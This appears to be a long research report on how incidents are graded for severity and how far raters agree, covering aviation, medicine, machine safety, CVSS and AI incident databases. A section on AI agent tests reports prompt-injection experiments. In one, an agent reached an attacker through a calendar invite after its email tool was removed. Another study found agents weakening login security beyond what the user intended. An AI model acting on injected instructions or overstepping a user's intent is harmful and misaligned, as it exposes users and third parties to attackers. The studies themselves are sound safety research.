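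According to IHI, probability is usually the most subjective part of the score, and the VA's matrix limits its influence. But that makes the score depend almost entirely on severity, which is also a matter of judgement when nobody was hurt.

The VA's rule refers to a reasonable "worst case", and one of the worked examples refers to the "most likely worst case scenario". Neither phrase sets a probability below which raters should ignore an outcome, so two raters could agree that the cylinder had a one in a thousand chance of leaking and still disagree about whether a leak was credible.

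### Counting people and barriers

European aviation authorities leave less to the rater's judgment. Under the *Cover Regulation*, published by the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), they grade an event by the worst likely accident it could have led to, not by what happened. EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme* sets out the procedure.

The rater first chooses the most likely type of accident, such as a mid-air collision or a fire, from a list of ten. The rater then estimates how many people could have died, based mainly on the size of the aircraft and whether it was near a populated area. The accident type and the estimate determine a severity letter. A possible mid-air collision involving an airliner with more than 100 seats gets an X, the highest grade.

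A separate score describes how close the accident came. The scheme lists eight barriers, each with a weight. The rater adds the weight of the barrier that stopped the accident to the weights of any still in reserve, then converts the total to a barrier score. If the airliner's crew avoided the collision by swerving at the last moment, with no other barrier left, the total is 1. This gives a barrier score of 1 and a rating of X1, or high risk. If the crew noticed the other aircraft early, with a warning system and a late swerve still in reserve, the weights are 2, 3 and 1. Their total of 6 gives a barrier score of 3 and a rating of X3, or elevated risk. The severity letter, X, is the same in both cases.

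This procedure is more consistent than asking for a reasonable worst case, but it can be unrealistic. A cargo plane as large as the airliner also gets an X, even if it carries only two pilots over an empty sea.

A laboratory could adapt the method by recording how many people were in the room and which protections were still working. With four people present, the shutdown would fall into the category for 2 to 19 possible deaths, but the rater would still have to decide whether it could have killed anyone.

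### Injury risk functions

For some accidents, researchers can estimate the probability of each level of injury instead of guessing a single outcome. An injury risk function gives the probability that a person suffers at least a certain level of injury at a given impact speed or force.

Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, fitted three such curves to 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle hit someone aged 16 or over. They graded each pedestrian's worst injury on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. The curves cover moderate injury or worse, serious injury or worse, and death. All three have the form p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where p is the probability. For a pedestrian and vehicle with the average characteristics of the sample, and an impact speed of v km/h:

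- Moderate injury or worse: z = 0.686 + 0.083 × (v − 42.79)
- Serious injury or worse: z = −0.460 + 0.091 × (v − 42.79)
- Death: z = −3.280 + 0.123 × (v − 42.79)

At 35 mph, v is 56.33. For death, z is −3.280 + 0.123 × 13.54 = −1.61, so the probability of death is about 17%. At 20 mph, v is 32.19, z is −4.58 and the probability is 1%. Subtracting each curve from the one for the next lower level of injury gives the share of pedestrians at each level. At 35 mph, 68.4% suffer at least a serious injury and 16.6% die, so 51.8% are seriously injured but survive. The table rounds these shares to whole percentages.

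| Outcome for the pedestrian | 20 mph (32 km/h) | 35 mph (56 km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| No injury or a minor one | 55% | 14% |
| Moderate injury | 26% | 18% |
| Serious injury or worse, but not fatal | 18% | 52% |
| Death | 1% | 17% |

*Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), published by IIHS, the insurance institute where Monfort and Mueller did the study, gives the risks at the same two speeds. Its figures differ from these calculations by at most two percentage points, probably because the printed formulas use rounded numbers.

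Suppose a driverless car just misses a pedestrian at either 20 mph or 35 mph. If the car had hit the pedestrian, the worst conceivable outcome would be death at either speed. The most likely outcome would be at most a minor injury at 20 mph and a serious one at 35 mph. If raters agree to treat an outcome as credible when its probability is at least 5%, the worst credible outcome is a serious injury at 20 mph and death at 35 mph. Raters still have to choose the cut-off, but they can choose it once and apply it to every case.

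Speed alone doesn't determine the distribution. At 35 mph, the risk of at least a serious injury is 52% for a car of median height and 91% for a pickup truck of median height, according to IIHS. The curves also depend on which crashes researchers have records of. Monfort and Mueller weighted their cases to match national figures because both of their databases contained too many severe crashes. The crashes were mostly in cities, and the curves don't apply to children.

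A near miss is also hard to grade because nobody knows how fast the car would have been going when it hit. *Will it stop?* (2026), a study of automatic emergency braking, assumes that a car whose braking fails hits at its original approach speed, which overstates the severity if the car would have slowed down at all. The study then multiplies the probability of injury at that speed by the probability that the braking fails. The product measures risk, so a rater who wants severity alone should use only the injury probability.

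Researchers can also estimate injury risks for robots with crash-test dummies. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, a 133 kg service robot struck the head of a child-sized dummy. At 3.1 metres a second, the measured accelerations corresponded to a 14% probability of a serious head injury, above the 5% that the study cites as the car industry's acceptable limit. At 1.0 and 1.5 metres a second, the head injury values were very low.

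An impact curve can't be used for case 4 because the ventilation agent didn't hit anyone. A comparable curve would need the concentration of the vapour or gas and how long people breathed it. If nobody measured the air, the rater has to go back to choosing an outcome.

### Severity scores in tests of AI agents

Researchers often test AI agents in simulations, where a dangerous action can't hurt anyone, so any severity grade is based on the harm the action could have caused. Researchers increasingly use language models to assign these grades.

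*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can plan household tasks safely for a robot. It defined 41 causes of hazard, such as putting metal in a microwave. Two language models scored each cause from 1 to 10, and the researchers used the average to grade it low, moderate, high or severe. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.94, so they ranked the causes in nearly the same order. But two models trained on similar text could easily share the same mistakes.

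The researchers also asked three judges from their own organisation to compare 30 pairs of hazards, and the majority agreed with the assigned order in 28. The two hazards in each pair had different grades, and in half the pairs the grades were at least two steps apart, which made those comparisons easier. The result supports the rough order of the hazards, but it doesn't show that "severe" corresponds to any particular injury.

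The grades also mix injury with damage to property. Putting a phone or other device in water is graded "high", while leaving a knife on the floor or a chair is only "moderate". All four causes in the injury category are graded "moderate" or lower, although many of the fire and electrical hazards, which can also injure people, are "severe". Farag and colleagues found that models were worse at recognising "high" hazards than "severe" ones. Their examples of "high" hazards are a sponge in a running microwave and a device in water, so this result is weak evidence about whether the models overlook serious danger to people.

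The grade also depends on the type of hazard rather than the situation, so a knife on the floor is "moderate" whether the home is empty or has a crawling baby in it.

Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, graded what software agents did after an attacker had hidden instructions in the material they were reading. The agents worked in a simulated office with email, a calendar and shared files. The scale has seven levels:

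| Level | Worst action the agent took |
|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing harmful |
| L1 | A harmful attempt that a control blocked |
| L2 | A reversible action that affected only the user |
| L3 | An irreversible action that affected only the user |
| L4 | An action that affected another party or shared resources |
| L5 | An action that gave someone more access or power |
| L6 | A chain of harmful actions of increasing severity |

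The scale revealed problems that a count of successful attacks missed. One defence reduced the measured attack success rate from 40% to zero by removing tools such as email. But in one run, the agent still reached the attacker by sending a calendar invitation, which is rated L4 on the scale.

To check the grades, Owiredu-Ashley compared three language models with a program that applied the scale by fixed rules. Across 188 runs, the models agreed closely with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement), but all three graded every L6 chain as L4. Half the runs were L0 and none were L1 or L2, so the result provides little evidence about the lower harmful levels. No people graded the runs, and the study did not compare the levels with injuries.

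For physical harm, the main weakness of Owiredu-Ashley's scale is its definition of "reversible". An action counts as reversible if the agent's environment offers a way to restore the previous state. An agent that turns off a patient's ventilator can turn it back on, but by then the patient may be dead. Owiredu-Ashley recognises that reversibility depends on the environment and would redo the list of tools for each new environment, so a hospital could mark turning off a ventilator as irreversible. That wouldn't raise the grade, because an action that affects another person is already L4. Sharing a file with an outsider is L5, so it would still rank above the patient's death.

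The ventilation agent in case 4 would get L4 if the rater considered only who was affected. The program would give it L0 because it counts an action as harmful only if it advances an attacker's goal, and case 4 had no attacker.

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, studied agents that operate a computer much as a person does. They made small changes to ordinary requests to see whether an agent would do something harmful that the user hadn't intended. In one example, a user wanted a restricted account, and the agent weakened the whole system's login security.

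Before each test, several language models scored the possible harm from 0 to 100 for severity and plausibility, and the researchers used the scores to choose which cases to run. Afterwards, a model graded the harm that occurred in the simulation from "none" to "critical". Three researchers then checked a sample of the results by majority vote. They agreed with the system on 79.5% of the runs it had flagged as harmful and 98% of 50 runs it had not flagged. They checked whether the agent had behaved harmfully, not whether "high" or "critical" was the right grade.

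The judges agreed only moderately when they rated the quality of the altered requests from 0 to 100, so scores on this scale may not be more precise than a handful of grades. The harms were breaches of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data and systems. A "critical" result could be the loss of important files, so it can't be compared with a critical injury in a medical device file.

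### Should near misses get high grades?

The best argument for grading near misses by potential severity is that they give early warning. According to the VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Root Cause Analysis*, near misses happen far more often than events that harm patients and offer an exceptional opportunity to learn.

IHI gives the example of a heart monitor in intensive care that failed to sound an alarm. The patient died, but nurses had seen the abnormal heartbeat and correctly followed an instruction not to resuscitate. The monitor hadn't caused the death, so the event had no actual severity grade. The same failure could have killed another patient, so its potential severity was catastrophic, and the hospital would investigate the monitor only for that reason.

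In another of IHI's examples, a patient slid off a shower chair and hit his face, hip and shoulder. X-rays showed no fractures, so the actual severity was minor, but the potential severity was catastrophic because similar falls had killed people. By the same reasoning, almost any fall in which a patient hits their head would be graded catastrophic. If a hospital has hundreds of such falls, the grade doesn't help it decide which to investigate first.

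VA raters use the actual or the potential grade, whichever is worse. This is sensible for deciding what to investigate, since an unnecessary investigation wastes some staff time while a missed danger could kill someone. It is a poor basis for injury statistics, because a near miss in the top grade would look like a death, as it could on CSET's first scale.

A record can preserve the warning without inflating the injury figures if it gives both actual and potential severity and explains the potential grade. For the ventilation agent, the entry might read: "Actual severity: no injury. Potential severity: major, because in the worst credible outcome one person faints and needs hospital treatment. Four people were present, staff noticed the shutdown, and the gas alarm was working." A rater who disagreed with "major" could still use the other details.

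## Do raters agree on the severity of AI incidents?

One rater might grade the ventilation agent's potential severity as "major" and another as "minor". Inter-rater agreement is how consistently independent raters give the same case the same grade. When it is low, an incident's grade depends heavily on who rated it. The evidence for AI incidents comes from a few small studies, most of which asked raters to sort incidents into categories rather than grade how badly anyone was hurt.

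### Three measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases that two raters grade identically, but it includes matches that happen by chance. Suppose two raters each label 90% of incidents "negligible" at random, without reading them. They will both choose "negligible" for about 81% of the incidents (0.9 × 0.9).

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, now called Cohen's kappa:

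- Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of cases that one rater put in a grade multiplied by the share that the other rater put there, summed over all grades. Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often than that.

Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, so a 4 against a 5 counts as much as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa, which Cohen added in 1968, makes large disagreements count more. In the quadratic version, the weight is the square of the distance between the grades, so a gap of one grade counts 1, a gap of two counts 4 and a gap of three counts 9:

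- Quadratic weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / chance weighted disagreement)

### A worked table

Suppose reviewers A and B grade the physical harm in 100 AI incidents as negligible, moderate or severe. Most of the incidents involve fake images, biased software or similar problems, and injured nobody.

| | B: negligible | B: moderate | B: severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
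| A: negligible | 90 | 3 | 1 | 94 |
| A: moderate | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| A: severe | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 94 | 4 | 2 | 100 |

The reviewers agree on 90 + 1 + 1 = 92 incidents. The calculation for plain kappa is:

- Chance agreement = 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.04 × 0.04 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.886
- Kappa = (0.92 − 0.886) / (1 − 0.886) = 0.30

For weighted kappa, six disagreements of one grade count 1 each and two disagreements of two grades count 4 each, which makes 14. The number of cases that chance predicts for each cell is its row total times its column total, divided by 100. Those numbers add up to 7.68 disagreements of one grade and 3.76 of two grades:

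- Chance weighted disagreement = 7.68 × 1 + 3.76 × 4 = 22.72
- Quadratic weighted kappa = 1 − 14 / 22.72 = 0.38

The two raters agreed 92% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.30 because nearly all their agreement was on incidents in which neither saw any harm. At least one of them saw some harm in ten incidents, and they gave the same grade to only two of those ten.

Now suppose the reviewers grade a different set of 100 incidents, with injuries of every severity. They have the same eight disagreements, but agree that 30 incidents are negligible, 30 are moderate and 32 are severe.

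| | Nearly all negligible | Evenly spread |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement | 89% | 33% |
| Kappa | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.90 |

Kappa is also unstable when injuries are rare. Suppose reviewer A rereads the incident in the original set that A graded negligible and B graded severe, finds a sentence about a skull fracture, and changes the grade to severe. Changing that one grade out of 200 raises the weighted kappa from 0.38 to 0.62.

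Real incident data are often this lopsided. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents had grade 1 and only 10 had grade 5. By the paper's index, the grades for direct physical harm were even more concentrated at the bottom of the scale.

High agreement with a low kappa also occurs in practice. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of language models acting as counsellors, compared a model's severity scores with human judgements of whether each of 100 dialogues was harmful. Agreement ranged from 77.9% to 86.8%, but kappa was only 0.327 to 0.387. By the kappa formula, chance alone would have produced agreement on between 64% and 80% of the dialogues.

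### The MIT pilot

In June 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative reported a pilot study of the tracker's classifications. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the original reports on ten incidents, one from each of the seven domains in MIT's classification of AI risks and a second from each of the three most common domains. They followed the same instructions as the tracker's language model and were told to ignore anything they knew from elsewhere.

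The reviewers graded each incident from 1 to 5 for ten types of harm, which gave 100 pairs of severity grades. Their agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.31. On a widely used scale, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and above 0.80 "almost perfect". The reviewers agreed more closely on the EU AI Act's risk levels, with a weighted kappa of 0.56, though that figure comes from only ten pairs of ratings. The initiative suggests that differences in the reviewers' experience, incomplete reports and the need for judgement all contributed to the disagreement.

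The 100 pairs come from only ten incidents, so they contain less information than 100 independent pairs would. A reviewer who misunderstands an article, or is generally strict, may shift several of that incident's ten grades at once. Ten different incidents could easily have produced a much higher or lower kappa.

The initiative gave no separate figure for physical harm. It chose the incidents to cover domains of risk, such as misinformation and privacy, so few of them may have involved an injury. Raters could have agreed well on broken bones and poorly on harm to democratic norms, or the reverse, and the combined kappa would not show it. Agreement can differ widely between categories. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, two annotators had an overall kappa of 0.76 but only 0.17 for the category of protections against conflicts of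 interest.

### Matching a low baseline

The MIT reviewers graded separately, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a grade for each rating. The initiative then had eight language models classify the same incidents and compared their answers with the agreed grades. Several models matched or exceeded the human figure of 0.31 for severity without any change to their instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 exceeded it by the most.

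MIT's *incident view*, a page for browsing the tracker's grades, describes the tool's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to the agreement between two experts. This is a modest achievement for severity, because two people who reach only 0.31 often disagree about how bad a harm was. A model's grades can match that figure and still often differ from the consensus. The page advises readers to treat patterns and trends as indicative and to check them by other means.

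The comparison also favours the models, because it measures them against the reviewers' consensus but measures the reviewers against each other. If the reviewers grade the lathe worker's broken arm 2 and 4, then settle on 3, the human baseline includes a disagreement of two grades, while a model that chooses 3 gets a perfect match. Each reviewer would probably also have agreed better with the consensus than with the other reviewer, because both helped to set it. It would be fairer to compare the models with each reviewer's original grades, or to have other people set the consensus.

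Another weakness in the pilot's results for the EU AI Act's risk levels is that the initiative tested its clarified instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to develop them. Four of the eight models initially had a negative weighted kappa, meaning that they agreed with the consensus less than chance predicts. After the initiative added five clarifications, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human baseline, but this improvement may not carry over to other incidents. The initiative plans a larger study, with more incidents and some held back for testing.

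Earlier spot-checks seem more reassuring. In April 2025, Mylius used them to estimate that about 20% of incidents had a severity grade one or two points away from a human evaluator's, and a few were much further off. Some of the larger gaps came from sparse or inconsistent reports. Disagreements were more common for qualitative types of harm than for quantitative ones. This suggests that physical harm may be among the easier types to grade, because injuries and deaths can be counted.

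The spot-checks are compatible with the pilot. If most grades are "negligible", a model can match people on about 80% of incidents and still have a low kappa. Each point also covered a smaller share of the scale at the time. In June 2025, an update to the AI Incident Tracker (2025) replaced the 0 to 10 scale with the current 1 to 5 scale and was meant to make the definitions less ambiguous. A two-point gap, which was a fifth of the old scale, is half of the new one.

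### Recognising an injury

Raters have an easier task if they only need to decide whether a certain kind of harm occurred. In 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* tested this kind of decision by using a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to search incident databases for events that fit a precise question, such as how many injuries autonomous vehicles caused in a year. The model decided whether each incident involved the right kind of system and the right kind of harm. An incident was a full match only if it involved both.

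Three people checked a sample for the question about vehicle injuries, and four checked a sample about chatbots and self-harm. The table shows the average kappa for pairs of people and for the model paired with each person.

| Decision | Between people | Model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle injuries: full match | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Vehicle injuries: right kind of system | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Vehicle injuries: right kind of harm | 0.80 | 0.51 |
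| Chatbots and self-harm: full match | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The model agreed with people on full matches better than people agreed with each other. But people agreed well on whether the vehicle had caused the right kind of harm, and the model did much worse. That result matters more for counting injuries than the overall figure of 0.69.

The raters also recorded severity, but the researchers reported no kappa for agreement on it. They call the whole exercise a sanity check because three raters form only three pairs and the model graded each incident only once. They also set aside one perfect score on the chatbot question because the rater might have seen the model's answers.

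*When AI Fails, What's Next?* found a similar pattern for responses to incidents. Kappa was 0.76 between two people, and 0.84 and 0.88 between each of them and the model. A model can agree with two people more than they agree with each other if its answers tend to fall between theirs. This level of agreement makes the model a reasonable substitute for one more annotator, but it doesn't show that the model's answers are more accurate.

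### Clinicians grading harm

The best agreement on severity comes from medicine. In a study of AI models and bad clinical advice, Lopez and colleagues had a clinician with at least five years' experience use the WHO scale to grade the potential harm of 259 bad suggestions. A second clinician independently graded 114 of them, and the two agreed on 89 (78.1%). Unweighted kappa was 0.716, and quadratic weighted kappa was 0.881 (95% confidence interval 0.810 to 0.931). The weighted figure is higher because most of the 25 disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

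The percentage is close to the lowest one in *MHSafeEval*, but the kappa is about twice as high. The clinicians spread their ratings across five grades, so they would have agreed by chance on only about 23% of the suggestions. In *MHSafeEval*, raters labelled each dialogue as harmful or not, and chance agreement is much more likely with only two labels.

The clinicians had an easier task than the MIT reviewers. They graded one kind of harm instead of ten, and they had a full medical case record, while the MIT reviewers worked mainly from news articles. The WHO scale also ties its grades to observable consequences, such as a longer hospital stay or a life-saving operation. The study can't show which of these differences mattered most, but it shows that people can agree closely on the severity of physical harm when they have good information and clear criteria for each grade.

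The result is also limited because it covers only potential harm and the 114 ratings aren't fully independent, since each case supplied three to six suggestions. When the two clinicians disagreed, the researchers kept the more severe grade. This cautious rule raises grades only for suggestions that had a second opinion. Some of the other 145 suggestions would probably have received higher grades if a second clinician had graded them too.

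In the second case, involving the dosing system, two clinicians with the patient's hospital notes might well agree that the seizure was moderate, but two reviewers with only a short news item would have to guess whether the paramedics' injection had saved the patient's life.

### A larger check, but not of severity

In October 2026, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*) used human coders to classify 1,331 reported incidents in which AI had harmed or endangered children. To measure agreement, they compared two coders' independent answers on a random sample of 150 incidents, fifteen times as many as in the MIT pilot.

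Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the way the system had failed. Jiao and colleagues follow a stricter convention than the labels in the MIT pilot. It requires an alpha above 0.80 for firm conclusions and allows only tentative ones between 0.67 and 0.80, so they treat their findings about causes of failure as provisional.

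The coders didn't grade severity. Their closest measure was a yes-or-no flag for a plausible worst case, which they used when it was unclear from the reports whether the harm had fully occurred. Cohen's kappa for this flag was 0.58, which suggests that people disagree a fair amount about potential harm even before they try to grade it. This is consistent with the difficulty of choosing a credible outcome for the ventilation agent.

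The MIT pilot, though small, is therefore the most direct test of whether people agree on severity grades for AI incidents. A better test for physical harm would include many incidents with injuries, from bruises to deaths, and report their grades separately. With only a few injuries in the sample, changing one grade could change the result, as in the worked table.

### Consistency, agreement and truth

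A language model's ratings can be consistent without matching people's ratings. In the MIT pilot, each model classified every incident three times. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, averaging 94% across the five classifications. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least consistent, at 69%, yet it was among the three models that agreed best with the human consensus on severity.

Models can also agree with each other but disagree with people. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), one reviewer sorted 1,200 incidents into categories of security risk. Without seeing the models' answers, the reviewer disagreed with their consensus 75% of the time. The reviewer's final decisions overrode the consensus on 553 incidents, or 46%. Disagreement may have fallen because the models' answers helped the reviewer correct mistakes, or because the reviewer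 deferred to them. A second reviewer who hadn't seen those answers could have helped to show which.

Like the MIT tracker, the OECD's database uses severity labels written by a language model, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. If both databases give an incident the same grade, it could be because similar models labeled it from the same articles.

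People and models can agree perfectly on a grade that is wrong. If early reports on the driverless car mention only minor injuries and the pedestrian later dies, everyone who relies on those reports may agree on a grade that is too low. The MIT pilot couldn't detect this kind of error because the reviewers and the models worked from the same reports.

Researchers can detect it by comparing the database with an independent record. Abraham, Chen and colleagues did this for trends in autonomous vehicle incidents in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They divided the course of a type of AI incident into six phases, much as epidemiologists do for an epidemic. They worked out the phases from the AI Incident Database alone, then compared the result with reports that California requires by law. The two sources agreed barely more often than chance would predict (kappa = 0.062).

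That study compared phases rather than severity grades. To test the grades, researchers would have to match each incident with a hospital, police or coroner's record. In the driverless car incident, a death certificate would show whether the pedestrian died, even if every rater had graded the harm "minor".

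## How well do raters agree in machine safety, medicine and security?

The MIT pilot had two reviewers and ten incidents. Researchers in machine safety, medicine and software security have tested agreement among many more raters. Some of their studies also show why raters disagree and which remedies reduce the disagreement.

### Machine injuries on six scales

Gauthier and colleagues used their lathe robot scenario in an experiment on how practitioners grade machine injuries. The 25 participants were safety advisors from industry associations, maintenance and safety staff from companies, and engineers who specialise in machine safety. Each graded four scenarios on six severity scales. The researchers suspected flaws in five of the scales and had found none in the sixth.

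The table gives the percentage of practitioners who chose the most common grade. Each scenario stated the possible injury, so the practitioners didn't have to predict it.

| Scale | Punching machine: bruises, cuts | Driverless factory vehicle: bruising, simple fracture | Paper rewinder: amputation | Lathe robot: multiple fractures, concussion, death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three grades, vague terms | 100% | 68% | 88% | 100% |
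| Four grades, vague terms | 80% | 64% | 100% | 87% |
| Four grades, overlapping definitions | 60% | 56% | 92% | 74% |
| Two grades | 100% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Three grades with a gap between them | 56% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Four grades, no flaw found | 92% | 68% | 96% | 100% |

On average, 83% of the 25 practitioners, or about 21, chose the most common severity grade. When they graded the probability of harm in the same scenarios, the average was 49%. On the two-grade scale, the share choosing the most common grade can't fall below 52%, because at least 13 of 25 people must choose the same one.

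The simple fracture caused the most disagreement on five of the six scales. On the two-grade scale from the standard ISO 14121-2, 60% of practitioners called it serious and 40% slight, so two picked at random would agree only about half the time. The scale gives fractures as an example of a serious injury but also describes serious injuries as usually irreversible, so a broken arm is hard to classify, as it is under ISO 13849-1.

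Overlapping definitions reduced agreement the most. On that scale, the two lowest grades both include a "minor injury", and 19 of the 25 practitioners complained about the definitions when they graded the bruises and cuts. The top two grades also overlap, since one covers a death or a severe injury and the other covers several deaths or several severe injuries. This second overlap probably explains why only 74% agreed about the robot, compared with at least 87% on every other scale.

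Practitioners often complained about vague terms, but these affected the grades less. One scale puts a "serious" injury in the middle grade and a "grievous" one at the top. For the amputation, 13 practitioners objected to such wording, yet 88% chose the same grade. A gap between grades could increase agreement. On the scale with a gap, 88% agreed on the grade for the simple fracture, more than on any other scale. This was probably because the next grade up was for people scarred for life, blinded or killed.

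Before the experiment, the researchers had proposed rules for building severity scales:

- Define each grade with more than a single or vague term.
- Don't use the same term in two grades.
- Use three to five grades.
- Leave no gaps between grades.

The experiment strongly supports the rule against overlaps. It gives little support to the rule about the number of grades, because agreement averaged 90% on the two-grade scale and 89% on the scale without a known flaw. Gauthier and colleagues still cautiously recommend three to five grades. The better argument for that range is that two grades lose too much information. Several practitioners disliked having so few, and one objected that a simple fracture got the same grade as a death.

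### Harm to patients

Many US hospitals grade incidents on a harm scale from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015) describes two surveys in which hospital managers graded short descriptions of incidents. The first went to 921 managers in 2011. The second went to 13,280 in 2012 and used a revised scale.

Kappa was 0.51 for the old scale and 0.47 for the revised one. With either scale, fewer than 60% of respondents agreed on a single grade in three of the nine scenarios. Respondents had trouble separating an injury that only needed extra treatment from temporary harm on the old scale, and moderate harm from mild or severe harm on the revised one.

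A conference paper, *Reliability of a rating scale to measure severity of adverse healthcare events*, describes a more controlled test of the AHRQ scale. Nine doctors, nurses and pharmacists took a standard training session and then graded the same 400 cases, including falls, infections and medication errors. Kappa was again 0.51. The raters agreed most about deaths and least about mild harm.

Nurses in South Korea agreed much less. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2020), 287 nurses at two hospitals graded nine incidents on a seven-grade scale based on the NCC MERP index, and kappa was only 0.21. For a mislabelled specimen, 110 nurses chose moderate harm, 66 chose severe harm and 103 chose the top grade, which the researchers had defined as an error that may have contributed to a death. *Accuracy of harm scores entered into an event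 reporting system* (Abbasi, Adornetto-Garcia and Johnston, 2015) also found relatively poor agreement when nurses at a US cancer centre graded ten scenarios on two versions of the AHRQ scale.

Avoidable harm was rare in the cases reviewed for *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*. In 92.9% of 3,447 cases, pairs of general practitioners agreed on whether it had occurred, but kappa was just 0.12.

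### Two teams, one hospital process

Hospitals also grade harms that haven't happened yet. In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team maps a process, such as giving a drug, and lists the ways it could go wrong. It then scores each failure for severity, probability and how hard it would be to detect, usually from 1 to 10. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, which it uses to decide what to fix first.

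In *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Shebl (2010) had two teams separately analyse the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can damage the kidneys and hearing. The teams came from two hospitals in the same English health service trust, and both included doctors, nurses and pharmacists. A leader took both teams through the same steps without joining in their discussions, and the members of each team had to agree on every score.

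Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. The teams' severity scores for those 17 differed significantly (p = 0.028), as did their detection scores. The difference in their probability scores fell just short of significance (p = 0.069). The risk priority numbers for the shared failures added up to 1,165 for one team and 4,518 for the other.

The teams would have set very different priorities. No failure was in both teams' top five. One team was most concerned about prescribing and monitoring, while the other's top three failures were errors in giving the drugs. If the trust had acted on every failure with a risk priority number of at least 168, it would have addressed three from one team's list and 34 from the other's.

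Shebl compared only two teams, which is too few to show how large such differences usually are. The members' jobs may explain part of the gap, since one team had four pharmacists and the other had two pharmacists and a laboratory manager. But hospitals can't easily avoid this problem, because every team has its own mix of people.

### Software vulnerabilities

For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 people who were using CVSS to assess vulnerabilities and had used it for six and a half years on average. Each scored four security problems with version 3.1.

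The researchers focused on three metrics that experts had described as difficult: attack vector, user interaction and scope. Participants had the most trouble with scope. For all five vulnerabilities used to test it, about 60% chose "unchanged" and 40% chose "changed". Some admitted that they had never fully understood the metric.

Disagreement about one metric can change a vulnerability's severity band. One of the five vulnerabilities was a flaw in the Chrome browser that let an attacker run code through an image in a PDF file. Its official score is 8.8, which is high, but changing only the scope metric raises it to 9.6, which is critical. A company that fixes critical vulnerabilities first might therefore fix this one right away or leave it for later, depending on who scored it.

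Nine months after the survey, 59 of the participants scored two of the problems again, mixed with two they hadn't seen before. Of them, 68% put at least one repeated problem in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed band, with 27 going up and 24 going down. Because the changes were almost evenly split, the participants were inconsistent rather than noticeably stricter or more lenient than before.

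These figures probably overstate how often ratings of ordinary vulnerabilities change. Wunder and colleagues chose two of the four repeated problems because participants had disagreed about them more than about similar ones. The other two were weaknesses that can help an attacker but do no damage by themselves, and some participants thought CVSS shouldn't apply to them.

Scorers also disagree with the US National Vulnerability Database. Wunder and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Holm and Afridi, who had 384 people score vulnerabilities with version 2 of CVSS. Their severity ratings differed from the database's in 38% of cases. The database may have been wrong in some of those cases, since participants in the later survey complained that it doesn't always follow the CVSS guidelines.

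FIRST removed the scope metric in version 4.0, which has separate ratings for effects on the vulnerable system and on other systems. This could reduce disagreement, but Wunder and colleagues ran their surveys before version 4.0 was released, so they couldn't test whether it does.

### Why raters disagree

Raters often lack the facts they need. The nurses who graded the mislabelled specimen may have had different consequences in mind, since a hospital might catch such an error the same day or treat the wrong patient because of it. CVSS users commented 67 times that they needed more context to rate the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability, but only 20 times for attack vector, user interaction and scope combined. Wunder and colleagues chose the last three metrics partly because they depend less on context. Their results are therefore little evidence of whether analysts would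 agree on the metrics that come closest to describing harm to a patient.

Agreement can be fairly good when raters have enough information. In *Getting the whole story*, a study of patient complaints and staff reports, two researchers graded the harm in about 100 patient reports and reached a weighted kappa of 0.63. They had left out reports with too little information about harm. An AI incident database would lose many of its records if it did the same.

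Unclear anchors cause disagreement even when raters have the same facts. All 25 machine safety practitioners knew that the vehicle could cause a simple fracture, but they disagreed about which grade it belonged in. The AHRQ respondents had a similar problem with "moderate" harm.

Some disagreements arise because one person grades what happened and another grades what could have happened. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the two antibiotic teams' forecasts with three years of incident reports from the same trust and found 13 reports of failures the teams had predicted. Staff had graded all 13 as no harm or minor harm. The teams had mostly rated the severity of the same kinds of failure at 5 to 7 out of 10, and in three cases at 8, which meant a major injury.

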